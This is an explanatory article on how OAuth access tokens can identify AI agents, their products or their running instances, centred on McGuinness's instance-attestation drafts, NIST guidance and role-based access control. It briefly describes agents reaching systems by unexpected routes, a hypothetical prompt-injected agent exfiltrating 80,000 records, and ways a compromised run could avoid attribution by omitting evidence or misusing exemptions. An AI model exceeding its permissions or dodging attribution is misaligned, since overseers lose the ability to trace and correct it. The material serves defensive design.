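# Identity and Category Attestation in Authorisation Credentials for AI Agents

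## What a credential can say about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model, using outside tools and services between calls, until it finishes its task. To read a calendar, query a customer database or place an order, the agent sends a request to a service, which another organisation often runs. The service decides whether to comply by checking a credential, a piece of data in which a party it trusts vouches for facts about the request. Those facts may concern the particular agent ("this is run 0412 of the Ledger agent"), a class it belongs to ("this is an AI agent"), or only the permission ("whoever holds this may read invoices until noon"). Engineers and privacy specialists disagree about which of these an agent's credential should carry. The choice affects how far the damage from a stolen credential spreads, whether anybody can trace a harmful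 action afterwards, and how much a service learns about the people behind the agents.

Most of the existing mechanisms come from OAuth 2.0, a family of standards that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has published since 2012. The proposals specific to AI agents are newer, and most are individual Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that one or a few people submit. These drafts don't commit the IETF to anything, and they expire after six months unless renewed.

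### How a request gets permission

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, while authorisation settles whether the request may go ahead. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service that knows which software is asking still knows little about whether to let it proceed, and that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

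Before OAuth, a person who wanted one program to fetch her data from another service commonly gave the program her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The program has to store the password and gains access to everything it protects. The owner cannot revoke one program's access without revoking access for all of them, and a break-in at any one program exposes everything the password protects. OAuth instead gives the program its own credential, an access token, with a limited scope and lifetime.

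Suppose that Priya, an accountant, wants an agent product called Ledger to read the invoices that her firm keeps with an online invoice service. (Priya and Ledger are inventions. The steps are Hardt's.)

1. Ledger's vendor registers the product with an authorisation server, the server that checks requests for access and issues tokens. The server assigns it a public identifier, the client_id, and Ledger is now a registered client.
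2. Ledger sends Priya's browser to the authorisation server, where she logs in and approves the request to read invoices. She is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts.
3. The authorisation server passes Ledger a code by way of the browser. Ledger authenticates itself to the server, hands in the code and receives an access token.
4. Ledger attaches the token to its request. The invoice service, which is the relying party here, checks that the token is valid and covers the request, and returns the invoices.

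Priya's password never reaches Ledger. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this flow unchanged for agents, with the agent as the client. When an agent works on its own behalf, it skips Priya's step and authenticates with only its own credentials. The paper adds a rule specific to agents: the language model must never have access to the credentials, so that a malicious instruction in its input cannot make it disclose them. The program around the model holds the token instead. The paper is an individual draft, and version 03, dated July 2026, expires on 7 January 2027.

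### Inside a token

Some access tokens are opaque strings that the relying party looks up with the authorisation server. Others are signed lists of statements, called claims, that the relying party can read for itself. Ledger's token might contain these:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example",
  "exp": 1790000000,
  "sub": "priya",
  "client_id": "ledger",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
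  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm3x..." },
  "act": { "sub": "ledger" }
}
```

The first three claims identify the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and when it expires. The sub ("subject") claim identifies the principal, client_id identifies the registered client, and scope specifies the permission. The last two claims need more explanation.

Without the cnf claim, this would be a bearer token, which works for anyone who gets a copy, for example from a log file or a crash dump. The claim makes it a sender-constrained token by recording the fingerprint ("thumbprint") of a public key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, standardised one way to do this. The client generates a key pair and, with every request, signs a small proof that covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the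 token. The relying party checks that the signing key matches the thumbprint in the token. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce the proof. DPoP proves only possession of a key. Fett and colleagues state that it does not authenticate the client, and hostile code running inside a browser-based client can sign with the key as the client can.

The act (for "actor") claim distinguishes an agent that acts under its own name from one that uses its user's identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) calls using the user's identity impersonation. The agent receives a token that identifies the user, and within the limits of that token, no recipient can tell the two apart. If Ledger impersonated Priya and read 4,000 invoices at three in the morning, the invoice service would identify the reader as Priya. In delegation, the token identifies the user in sub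 and the agent in act, so the service can identify Ledger as reading the invoices for Priya. If Ledger hands part of the job to another agent, the authorisation server can record the delegation chain by nesting one act claim inside another, with the current actor outermost and earlier ones within.

Many organisations do not delegate to agents this way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and others let them inherit human credentials. These figures come from another source and deserve some caution. An API key is a fixed secret string that works like a password for software. Kasselman and colleagues call API keys an antipattern for agents because they convey no identity and usually remain valid for a long time.

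Even within OAuth, deployments represent delegation differently. The blog post *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens* describes deployments in which delegation is only implied by context, or in which a service guesses it from the client_id. McGuinness (2026) makes the same criticism in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual draft (version 00, April 2026, expiring 1 November 2026), noting that the act claim exists but no specification defines a consistent way to use it across token types.

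### Seven answers to "which agent?"

In a request from Ledger, "the agent" could reasonably mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues separate the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the delegated authority, and warn that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions. A slightly finer division helps when reading tokens.

| "The agent" as | For example | In Ledger's token |
|---|---|---|
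| Model | The trained weights that Ledger calls | Absent |
| Product | Ledger, with its instructions and tools | Only by way of client_id |
| Operator | The company that runs Ledger | Absent |
| Registered client | The application registered as "ledger" | client_id, and here act too |
| Agent instance | The run that started for Priya at 14:25 | Absent |
| Key | The private key which that run holds | cnf, as a thumbprint |
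| Principal | Priya | sub |

The gap that matters most in the current debate is between the registered client and the agent instance. *OAuth registers clients. Agent platforms run instances*, a blog post that argues for naming instances, shows that this gap existed before agents. Microsoft's Office programs share a small set of registrations across millions of devices, so the same client_id appears on one person's laptop and another's phone. Microsoft tells the copies apart with its own signals, which OAuth does not define. An agent product may likewise run as thousands of instances, each lasting seconds or minutes, some of which start others.

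Even the client_id is weaker evidence than it looks. It is public, and Hardt forbids authorisation servers to accept it alone as authentication. He assumes that anyone can extract the secrets shipped with software that runs on the user's own machine, and he forbids the authorisation server to rely on authentication with those secrets to identify the client. A token from an agent on a laptop may therefore carry the client_id of a product that did not send the request.

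The drafts are not always clear about which layer they refer to. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have a unique identifier, and they put the agent's identity in client_id. If a thousand runs of Ledger share one client_id, the claim uniquely identifies the product but not the run. Flanagan reports that a joint session of two working groups at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, discussed this point, and observes that people have been imprecise about the difference between a piece of software and an instance of it.

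The act claim does not close the gap by itself either. Jones and colleagues ask only that its contents identify the acting party, and their examples contain an administrator's address in one case and a service's web address in another. In Ledger's token, act only repeats the product's name. An authorisation server could instead write "ledger/run-0412" there, essentially as *OAuth registers clients* proposes, and the claim would then identify a single instance.

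### Counting the suspects

Privacy engineers use the term "anonymity set" to describe how closely a credential identifies somebody. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a set of individuals who share the same attributes, so that a particular observer cannot distinguish them. An earlier draft by Hansen and Tschofenig (2011) treated such a set as necessary for anonymity. Both documents are about people, but the idea also applies to AI agents. The anonymity set of an agent's credential contains all the agents that could have presented it, as far as the relying party can tell.

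Let N be the number of agents that could have presented a given credential. If that credential is involved in an incident, there are N suspects. Identity attestation is a vouched-for statement with N = 1, and category attestation is one with N greater than 1.

Suppose Ledger's vendor runs 1,000 instances under one client_id, and one of them copies Priya's invoices to an outside address. The invoice service's log shows a valid token for "ledger", with Priya's consent and the right scope. Her name would narrow the search only with a record of which instances were serving her, which the invoice service does not have. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely instances takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits of information, or about ten yes-or-no answers, which the log does not contain.

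If the token also carries the data-centre region, and there are four regions of equal size, the region supplies two bits and leaves 250 possible agents. If the token then adds a role that ten of those 250 hold, 3.3 bits are still missing. If only one agent in the region holds the role, then N = 1, and the two category claims together identify the agent as surely as a serial number would. Identity and category therefore differ in degree. A designer who wants to keep agents indistinguishable has to check how many agents share the full combination of claims.

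N is a crude measure because it counts the instances that remain possible without weighting them by probability. If traffic patterns put half the probability on one instance and spread the rest evenly over the other 999, the missing information (the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p) falls to about six bits while N stays at 1,000. N also depends on the observer. The vendor may have a record of which run served which customer, so N may be 1 for the vendor even though the invoice service cannot rule out any instance in the fleet.

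A bearer token that names run 0412 shows which run the server issued it to, but any holder of a copy could have presented it, so the name alone does not bring N down to 1. A key thumbprint without a name links requests to each other but does not identify who made them. If each run keeps its own key, the invoice service can sort its log by key and know that each group of requests came from a single key holder. It cannot match a group to a run unless somebody keeps a table of keys and runs, and *OAuth registers clients* argues that no such table exists for short-lived instances with fresh keys. Any process can generate a key pair, so the thumbprint does not even establish that its holder is a genuine copy of Ledger.

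### The proof, the rule and the log

People arguing about agent credentials often confuse what the credential proves, what the access rule checks and what the log keeps. Different people usually decide each of these. The authorisation server's operator decides what goes into the token, the relying party's administrator writes the access rule, and whoever sets the retention policy decides what stays in the log for later investigations.

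A sample rule in *OAuth registers clients*, presented there for another purpose, lets a request read payments if the client is a certain planning agent, a certain issuer vouched for the instance, and the instance's identifier begins with the prefix for production systems. The token is an identity attestation because it names one instance, but the rule performs a category check, since it would admit any instance with that prefix.

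Delegation chains show a similar split. Jones and colleagues tell relying parties to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. They treat earlier actors in the chain as information that an investigator may want but that must not affect the access decision.

Investigators can also identify an agent more or less precisely from the logs than the relying party could from the token. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident audit records, but they also recommend that services log a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. If the invoice service receives a token that names run 0412 but records only the client_id, its investigators are left with 1,000 possible runs. When the token carries only a category, the two organisations can still find the run together if the invoice service logged the token's identifier and the authorisation server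 recorded which instance requested it.

Much of the case for naming instances thus concerns logs, while much of the case for categories concerns rules, and a system could satisfy both. It is harder to agree on whether the relying party should receive the name, or whether the vendor or the authorisation server should keep it until somebody has a reason to ask for it.

### Four positions

One position is to identify every running agent by putting a vouched-for instance identifier in each token, such as the proposed agent_instance_id claim, so that N = 1 for every relying party. Another is to check only the category and label the actor with a type or role, as the proposed OAuth entity profiles do with values such as ai_agent. Some cryptographers would have the agent prove that it belongs to a category without revealing which member it is, for instance with group signatures, which show that somebody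 in a group signed but not who. The remaining position is to prove only that the request is permitted, so that the service need not learn what is making it.

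## The case for naming each running agent

People who want every agent to have its own name usually start with a narrower complaint, that agents act under their users' names. Separating the agent's identity from the user's has wide support, including from the US government's standards agency. A further step is to name each run of the agent inside the access token. Karl McGuinness, who also wrote the OAuth Actor Profile, specifies this step in detail in two newer drafts.

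### Agents that borrow their users' names

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the guidance on digital identity that American agencies and companies use. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to software agents, and invited comments until 2 April. One question was whether an agent's identity should persist or last only as long as a task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* (2026). NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said in a talk that about 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.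 More respondents favoured adjusting existing standards than creating new ones for agents.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on those comments, starts with people who share their passwords and tokens with agents. When a person and an agent use the same credential, nobody can show which of them carried out a transaction. This matters most in areas such as payments and health records, where the parties need to prove who did what even if that person later denies it (non-repudiation). Bill Fisher and Galluzzo, who wrote the post, want organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to tie these to the person or system that operates the agent.

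FedScoop's October 2026 opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* makes the same complaint about logs, and adds that they hide cases in which an agent reached a system by an unexpected route while trying to finish its task. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains identity standards, also raised the problem in its response to NIST.

NIST argues in the post that asking the user to approve each action does not repair the record. Agents need new tools and data so often that users start to click "allow" without reading, and an approval given without reading the request is poor evidence that anybody authorised the action. NIST is also less confident about consumer services than about companies. A shop or bank has little control over the identity of an agent that its customer chose, and if the customer has given the agent her password, the business may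 not know that an agent is involved.

NIST followed this on 27 October with ten principles, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, every agent should be an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and investigators should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. It should have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a log it cannot alter should record its actions.

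The principles also call for controls beyond identity. One threat they address is the "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. NIST recommends countering this by combining explicit delegation, narrow permissions and predictable access decisions that stay separate from the agent's own reasoning. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not satisfy all ten principles. The project is meant to narrow that gap with demonstrations and, eventually, a practice guide with example implementations.

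In industry, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (March 2026) calls its core principles "agentic identity imperatives".

The trouble with borrowed passwords is a good reason to give Priya and her agent different names, but not yet a reason to name each run of Ledger separately. NIST's call for unique identifiers would fit a scheme with one identifier for Ledger as a product, shared by a thousand runs, or one with an identifier for each run. Fisher and Galluzzo come closest to the second when they write that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. But an authorisation server could issue a five-minute token to "ledger", and the invoice service still couldn't tell which of the thousand runs was responsible for a request.

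NIST's project also began with an easier case, because its concept paper left out external agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes. A company that runs its own agents can search its records to find out which run did what, but McGuinness's argument concerns an agent that somebody else runs.

### The planner-agent breach

In his blog post on instances, McGuinness imagines a company that uses planner-agent, an agent whose vendor runs thousands of instances. At 14:32 one instance, acting for an employee named Alice, calls the company's customer-records service and sends 80,000 records to an outside address. He presents the incident as plausible but does not cite a real case.

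The request passes every check. Alice has approved the permission, the token is valid, the access rule lets planner-agent read customer records, and the DPoP proof matches the key in the token. Hours later, software that monitors data leaving the company raises an alert.

Investigators can establish from the log that planner-agent read the records on Alice's behalf, with her approval, and that the requester held a particular key, but not which of the vendor's instances held it. They also can't tell whether the request came from the session Alice had opened or from a background process using a cached token, or whether another instance had started that process. The same intruder may be in the agents of the vendor's other customers. Because the company has no name more specific than planner-agent, it doesn't know whether it can stop the attacker without disabling the whole product.

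In McGuinness's account, the company then asks the vendor which instance was responsible, and the exchange goes on for days. The vendor replies that its logs do not record the instance for OAuth requests. It can cut off the company's access only through a coordinated change of credentials, and it is still investigating whether other customers are at risk.

Under his proposal, the token would have named the instance, search-sub-92ae, which the vendor's issuer had vouched for at 14:30. It would also have named its parent instance, planner-7f3c. The company could have reported search-sub-92ae, and the vendor could have stopped vouching for that instance alone while the others kept working.

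This would help with some of the investigators' questions more than others. They would know the instance and its parent, and would have a narrower remedy than disabling the product. They still would not know whether other customers' agents were compromised, but they could start by checking the other instances that planner-7f3c had started around the same time. They would still need the vendor to learn what search-sub-92ae had read beforehand, or why it sent the records away, because the name only points to the vendor's records.

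With better records, the company and the authorisation server could have worked out the same name later. Even this requires half of McGuinness's mechanism, since an authorisation server can record an instance only if the instance has identified itself. The other half puts the name in the token, so the company would have it in its own log at 14:32 without relying on the authorisation server's records. The company's systems could also use the name before anything went wrong, for example to slow down one instance that was making too many requests.

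It is unclear how often companies get stuck this way. McGuinness asks readers whether his scenario "overdramatizes" a problem that vendors have already solved internally.

### How a run gets its name

McGuinness divides the mechanism between two drafts. *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026) specifies how a running copy of any program identifies itself to an authorisation server, and *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds what agents need. As of July 2026 both were individual drafts. The first (version 01, June 2026) expires on 25 December 2026 and the second (version 00, dated 4 July 2026) on 5 January 2027, unless he renews them. They depend on two more individual drafts, the Actor Profile and the OAuth Entity Profiles, so the details below could change if any of the four does. McGuinness writes that people across the industry are inventing agent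 identity claims independently, and that he wants to register common names for them before the differences become entrenched.

The attester is the party that vouches for instances. It is typically the agent platform's control plane, the software that starts, supervises and stops the vendor's agents. Before Ledger can use the profile, its vendor has to add the address of the attester it trusts to Ledger's registration with the authorisation server, along with a setting that turns the profile on.

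1. Priya approves Ledger's request to read her invoices, as in any OAuth flow. Her approval covers Ledger as a whole and not a particular run.
2. The control plane starts a run and gives it a key pair of its own. As attester, it also assigns the run an agent_instance_id. This value must be unique among all the instances the attester vouches for, whichever product they belong to, and it must stay the same for as long as the run lasts. The attester may not give it to another run while it is active or while an audit might need it.
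3. The attester signs a short statement that contains the identifier and the fingerprint of the run's key. McGuinness calls this the evidence.
4. The run sends the evidence to the authorisation server, together with the code from Priya's approval and a DPoP proof signed with its own key.
5. The authorisation server checks all of these and issues an access token that names the run and works only with the run's key.

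For run 0412 of Ledger, the evidence might look like this, with a few fields left out. (The values are invented and the fields are McGuinness's.)

```
{
  "iss": "https://runs.ledger.example",
  "sub": "https://runs.ledger.example/0412",
  "aud": "https://login.example",
  "client_id": "ledger",
  "agent_instance_id": "https://runs.ledger.example/0412",
  "exp": 1789998500,
  "jti": "e51c...",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm3x..." }
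}
```

The identifier is a web address under a domain that the attester controls. McGuinness recommends this form because anyone who reads the identifier can see who assigned it. The identifier deliberately appears in both sub and agent_instance_id. The authorisation server must reject the evidence if the two differ, which he describes as a check for errors that takes little effort. The attester may also add claims about the platform, the model and the hardware used for the run.

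The authorisation server looks up Ledger's registration and confirms that it lists this attester. It verifies the attester's signature, checks the evidence's serial number (jti) to make sure nobody has already used it, and confirms that the key in cnf signed the DPoP proof. It also checks that the client_id in the evidence matches the client making the request. An attester may serve several products, and this check stops evidence about one product's run from being used for another.

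If everything matches, the server issues the token:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example",
  "exp": 1790000000,
  "sub": "priya",
  "client_id": "ledger",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm3x..." },
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://runs.ledger.example",
    "sub": "https://runs.ledger.example/0412",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent client_instance",
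    "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm3x..." }
  }
}
```

The top level is the same as in an ordinary Ledger token, but act is different. Its sub now identifies one run instead of repeating the product's name, and its iss identifies the attester that vouched for that run. The sub_profile claim contains two category labels, one for AI agents and one for running instances of a client. A token under this profile therefore attests to both identity and category. If Ledger were acting on its own behalf, without Priya, the server would put the run's identifier in the top-level sub and leave out act.

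In McGuinness's worked example, the evidence lasts five minutes and the token thirty. A project tracker receives the token and uses both kinds of claim. If the token carries the ai_agent label, the tracker can require a person to confirm any destructive action, and this rule needs only the category. The tracker also needs something that tells instances apart, because it counts requests separately for each one so it can slow down a runaway session without affecting the platform's other agents.

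McGuinness considered other ways to represent an instance. The simplest was to register every run as its own client, which he rejects partly because runs start and end too quickly for a registry. Another was to add a top-level claim just for instances. He accepts that newcomers would find such a claim easier to read, but every authorisation server, library, audit tool and access rule would need to support it, and the act claim already identifies whoever is acting for somebody else. He was less sure how a run should present its evidence. At first he reused a parameter from OAuth token exchange for every kind of request, but version 01 of his draft introduces a new parameter, client_instance_assertion, and keeps the old one only for token exchange.

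The OAuth working group has its own overlapping draft on attestation-based client authentication, which lets a copy of a program prove to the authorisation server that it is genuine. The draft does not specify how to represent the copy in the access token, so the invoice service would still see only "ledger". Platforms that use this method can add McGuinness's claims to the signed statement they already send, and the resulting token takes the same form.

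### A parent and its sub-agent

Suppose that run 0412 starts another run, 0977, to list the overdue invoices. If the new run needs an access token of its own, the attester gives it an identifier and signs evidence about it, just as it did for its parent. Run 0977 then presents this evidence to the authorisation server along with 0412's access token and asks to exchange them for a new one. It receives this:

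```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example",
  "exp": 1790000000,
  "sub": "priya",
  "client_id": "ledger",
  "scope": "invoices:list",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Vt8k..." },
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://runs.ledger.example",
    "sub": "https://runs.ledger.example/0977",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent client_instance",
    "cnf": { "jkt": "Vt8k..." },
    "act": {
      "iss": "https://runs.ledger.example",
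      "sub": "https://runs.ledger.example/0412",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent client_instance"
    }
  }
}
```

The principal is still Priya, and the client is still Ledger because both runs are copies of the same product. The outer act entry identifies run 0977, which is making the request, and the entry inside it identifies run 0412, which started 0977. The top-level cnf now contains the fingerprint of 0977's key, so run 0412 could not use this token even if it obtained a copy. The permission has also narrowed from reading invoices to listing them.

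McGuinness calls this an attested delegation chain. An authorisation server that follows the profile may add an agent instance to the chain only if that instance presented evidence when it joined, so an attester's signature backs each new entry, whereas an entry in an ordinary delegation chain may be only an unverified assertion. The server also keeps the parent's entry when it adds the child's, so a run's identifier appears in the tokens of all its descendants. A compromised run therefore cannot hide its identity by starting other runs and working through them.

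The guarantee holds only within the profile's scope. If run 0977 belonged to another vendor and got its token from another authorisation server, the chain would depend on whatever trust the two organisations had arranged, and McGuinness adds no rules for that. The chain also doesn't record a helper that never needs its own token. If 0977 only told 0412 what to fetch, the only run identified to the invoice service would be 0412.

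It is also unclear how much information about the parent survives. The example in McGuinness's blog post keeps the fingerprint of the parent's key in the inner entry, as part of the history. The corresponding token in McGuinness's profile contains neither the parent's key nor its model, although the explanation beneath it still gives the model as if it were in the chain. This looks like a slip in an early draft. An investigator using 0412's key to match it with older requests would need to know which version to expect.

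### Why the key cannot serve as the name

The profile forbids authorisation servers to derive an instance's identity from its key, even though doing so would save the vendor from assigning identifiers. Every sender-constrained token already contains the fingerprint of a key. If each run has its own key, the fingerprint is different for each run and could serve as the run's name.

One reason is that keys change. Suppose the vendor moves run 0412 to another machine halfway through its work and gives it a new key. If the key were the name, the invoice service would treat 0412 as a new agent. Its count of 0412's requests would return to zero, any restriction it had placed on 0412 would stop applying, and an investigator would later find 0412's history split in two. With an assigned identifier, the attester signs fresh evidence that pairs the old name with the new key, and the invoice service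 continues as before.

This has a small drawback. A refresh token, the longer-lived credential a client uses to obtain new access tokens, stays bound to the key the run held when the server issued it. If run 0412 changes its key, it cannot use its old refresh token and has to obtain new tokens through a fresh grant or a token exchange. McGuinness considered letting the run keep the refresh token by presenting its new key with fresh evidence, but decided against it because the safety of refresh tokens would then also depend on the attester.

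A key fingerprint is also uninformative as a name. The attester can look up "run 0412" and find a session, a start time and a customer, but it would need a table matching keys to runs before it could look up "Qm3x...". Using the fingerprint as a name would only repeat what the cnf claim already provides.

This is also why DPoP alone does not identify the running agent. In the planner-agent story, the valid DPoP proof did not help the investigators because it showed only that the sender held a key, which any process can generate. McGuinness adds two problems that arise when the company tries to respond. The company can't block a compromised instance by its key unless it knows which key belongs to that instance. DPoP also covers only the current holder, so when one instance starts another, the proof contains no information about the parent.

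Certificates do better because they supply a name that an issuer vouches for, and often a way to revoke it. In SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running workloads, the issuer can give each workload a certificate containing its name, and the workload can prove that it holds the matching key when it opens a connection. But the certificate is tied to the connection, not the token. A service further along the chain receives only the token, as does an auditor who works from token records, so neither would find the name.

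McGuinness therefore insists on combining the name, the attester's signature and the key. Run 0412's name would be self-asserted without the signature, and if the key were missing, anyone who copied the evidence could pass as 0412 until the evidence expired.

### No evidence, no token

The profile would be of little use if a run could choose whether to identify itself. If run 0412 requested a token without the evidence and the authorisation server issued an ordinary Ledger token, the invoice service could not distinguish that token from one held by any of the other 999 runs. An attacker who controlled run 0412 would therefore have good reason to leave out the evidence.

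For this reason McGuinness makes evidence compulsory for any client whose registration turns the profile on, and the authorisation server must refuse such a client's request for a new token if it comes without evidence. The exception is a refresh request, which may omit fresh evidence. The new token then carries the name that the server recorded the first time. If a refresh request does include evidence, it must come from the same attester and name the same run, so that the named run cannot change between tokens.

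A second exception covers requests that don't come from agents, such as those the control plane may make for its own housekeeping. The registration or the server's policy can exempt these requests, which then produce ordinary tokens that don't identify an instance. This could weaken the scheme, because an agent that obtained the control plane's credentials could presumably use the exemption to get a token that doesn't identify the agent.

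The arrangement is optional for vendors and off by default. A relying party that wants names from everyone would have to write an access rule that rejects tokens without them, and it would lose the customers of vendors that had not adopted the profile. Vendors face a smaller risk that an authorisation server that doesn't support the profile may accept the evidence but leave the run's name out of the token, so McGuinness advises them to check the server's published settings before they depend on it.

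### What a name leaves undone

McGuinness says that his proposal would have made it possible to attribute the planner-agent breach, but would not have prevented it. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a document can still do everything its permissions allow, even if its name is correctly recorded. The damage depends on how broad those permissions are. Even after the company has identified the instance and the vendor has stopped vouching for it, tokens the instance already holds may keep working until they expire.

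The scheme also depends heavily on the attester. An authorisation server can check the attester's signature, but not whether the attester assigns identifiers properly. If Ledger's attester gave the same identifier to a pool of fifty runs, the token would look like an identity attestation even though N was 50. If it gave 0412's identifier to a different run the next day, investigators could blame the wrong run, and an instruction to block one could block the other. McGuinness recommends that clients list only attesters whose practices they have audited. But the client and the attester usually both belong to the vendor, so the vendor would be auditing itself, and the invoice service would have to trust the result.

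An intruder who controlled the attester could invent runs of any client that lists it. Somebody who could alter Ledger's registration could add an attester of his own without breaking into the existing one. The draft addresses a version of this problem in which the authorisation server has no record of an agent, and the list of trusted attesters comes from the agent's own side. McGuinness advises that the server honour such a list only if it can check each attester, for example against its own list of well-known platforms.

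Agents that run on people's own computers get a weaker guarantee. The agent generates its key on the laptop and logs in to the vendor's platform, usually with the user's account. The attester vouches that it opened a session for that account and tied the session to that key, but it does not vouch for the laptop. A thief with Priya's platform login could therefore have the attester name a run that the thief controls, and that run would appear to the invoice service as a correctly attested instance of Ledger acting under her account. To limit this risk, McGuinness recommends short-lived evidence for local agents and a cap on how quickly one account can create new runs.

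An identifier that lets investigators link an agent's actions during a run also lets every service the agent visits link them for as long as the run lasts. McGuinness suggests that vendors end an instance when its task or session ends, and that they avoid identifiers that would link parts of a user's life she considers separate.

He is most cautious about the ai_agent label that accompanies the name. The profile contains no test for what an agent is, so the attester decides whether a program counts as an autonomous agent, a script or an assistive tool. He forbids services from inferring any security guarantee from the label alone.

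## The case for checking only the role or category

Ledger's vendor starts all thousand runs from the same software, with the same instructions and tools. If Priya's consent covers Ledger and the invoice service lets run 0412 read her invoices, the service has no obvious reason to refuse run 0413. People who would check only the category argue more generally that administrators write access rules for categories of requester, so a service needs only the requester's category to apply its rule.

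A service can apply a rule that treats every run alike without identifying individual runs. It only needs to check that the requester is a Ledger run with permission to read invoices. If tokens also contained each run's name, the service would have to store and protect those names, and a thief who copied its log could use them to follow each run from request to request.

Copies also share their faults. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), points out that a fault in a shared agent platform can appear in all its agents at once, for example when an entry in the tool catalogue is compromised or a credential template grants too much. If a fault like this made run 0412 send invoices to an outside address, stopping 0412 would leave 999 runs with the same fault, and the company would have to disable Ledger anyway. McGuinness's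 targeted remedy is more useful when only one run has gone wrong, for instance because it read a malicious document.

Runs become less interchangeable as they work. One may have read a malicious document, and another may be using up the request allowance that all the runs share. To slow down only the second run, the service needs more than the category, such as a key or name by which to count requests. The argument for categories is therefore strongest for rules that depend only on the kind of requester and the action, and weaker for rules that depend on what a particular run has done.

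### The cost of registering every run

The best-known number on the category side comes from McGuinness, who argues for naming instances. He imagines 1,000 hosted agents that each start five short-lived sub-agents a day. If every sub-agent had to register as a client of its own, the authorisation server would have to process

1,000 × 5 × 365 = 1,825,000

registrations a year, or one about every 17 seconds. McGuinness offers this as a back-of-envelope figure, and both inputs are assumptions.

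OAuth registration assumes a small, slowly changing set of clients, with an administrator who considers each one. Although a database can easily hold 1.8 million rows, nobody can consider a new client every 17 seconds for programs that may finish within a minute. Relying parties would also have no way to tell which clients belong to the same product, so a rule that now applies to "ledger" would have to cover thousands of seemingly unrelated client_ids.

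The estimate is an argument against registering each instance separately, but not against putting an instance's name in the token. McGuinness's own scheme keeps Ledger's single registration. The 1.8 million sub-agents would need up to 1.8 million signed statements, each with an agent_instance_id, but software can issue these without human review. Keeping records of the names is much less work than administering 1.8 million clients.

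The number of runs is thus a good reason to avoid writing a separate rule for each one. McGuinness doesn't propose that either.

### Roles, users and sessions

Organisations faced a similar problem with employees long before they had AI agents. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) argued that civilian organisations needed an alternative to discretionary access control, in which a file's owner typically decides who else may use it. In their model, people get access only through roles, according to NIST's *Role-Based Access Control* page. As the idea became popular, vendors built incompatible versions of it, and Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) set out a common core in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*.

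In set notation, let U be the users, R the roles and P the permissions, where a permission is an operation on some object, such as reading invoices. An administrator maintains two lists:

UA ⊆ U × R

PA ⊆ P × R

The pair (u, r) is in UA if user u holds role r, and (p, r) is in PA if role r includes permission p. A user can hold many roles and a role can have many users, and the same goes for roles and permissions.

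To do any work, a user opens a session s and activates some of her roles in it. Each session belongs to one user, written user(s), who can activate only roles that she holds:

roles(s) ⊆ { r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA }

The system allows permission p in session s if at least one active role includes it, that is, if (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s).

The last test doesn't involve the user's identity. The service compares a permission with a set of roles and returns the same answer for everybody who has activated them. But the system can still identify the user, because the session belongs to her and her entry in UA limits which roles she can activate. Ferraiolo and colleagues also require that an administrator be able to look up all the roles of a user and all the users of a role. An organisation could therefore write every access rule in terms of roles and still record which individual opened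 each session.

Supporters of category-only credentials sometimes cite role-based access control as a precedent. It is a good precedent for rules that check a role, but it does not support the further claim that the credential should contain only the role. That claim needs a separate argument, usually about privacy.

Roles reduce administrative work in either case. Suppose Ledger's runs need twelve permissions. Granting these to 1,000 runs directly takes 12,000 entries, while using a role takes 1,000 entries in UA and twelve in PA. With the role, the administrator can withdraw a permission from every run by deleting one entry instead of 1,000. Ferraiolo and colleagues similarly note that when an employee changes jobs, the administrator can replace her role without revoking each of her old permissions.

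Some rules about roles depend on telling individuals apart. Ferraiolo and colleagues define static separation of duty as a set of roles and a number n, such that no user may hold n or more roles from the set. If the roles are "request payment" and "approve payment" and n is 2, nobody can approve a payment she requested. The administrator enforces this when she assigns roles, so the payment service can still check only the role.

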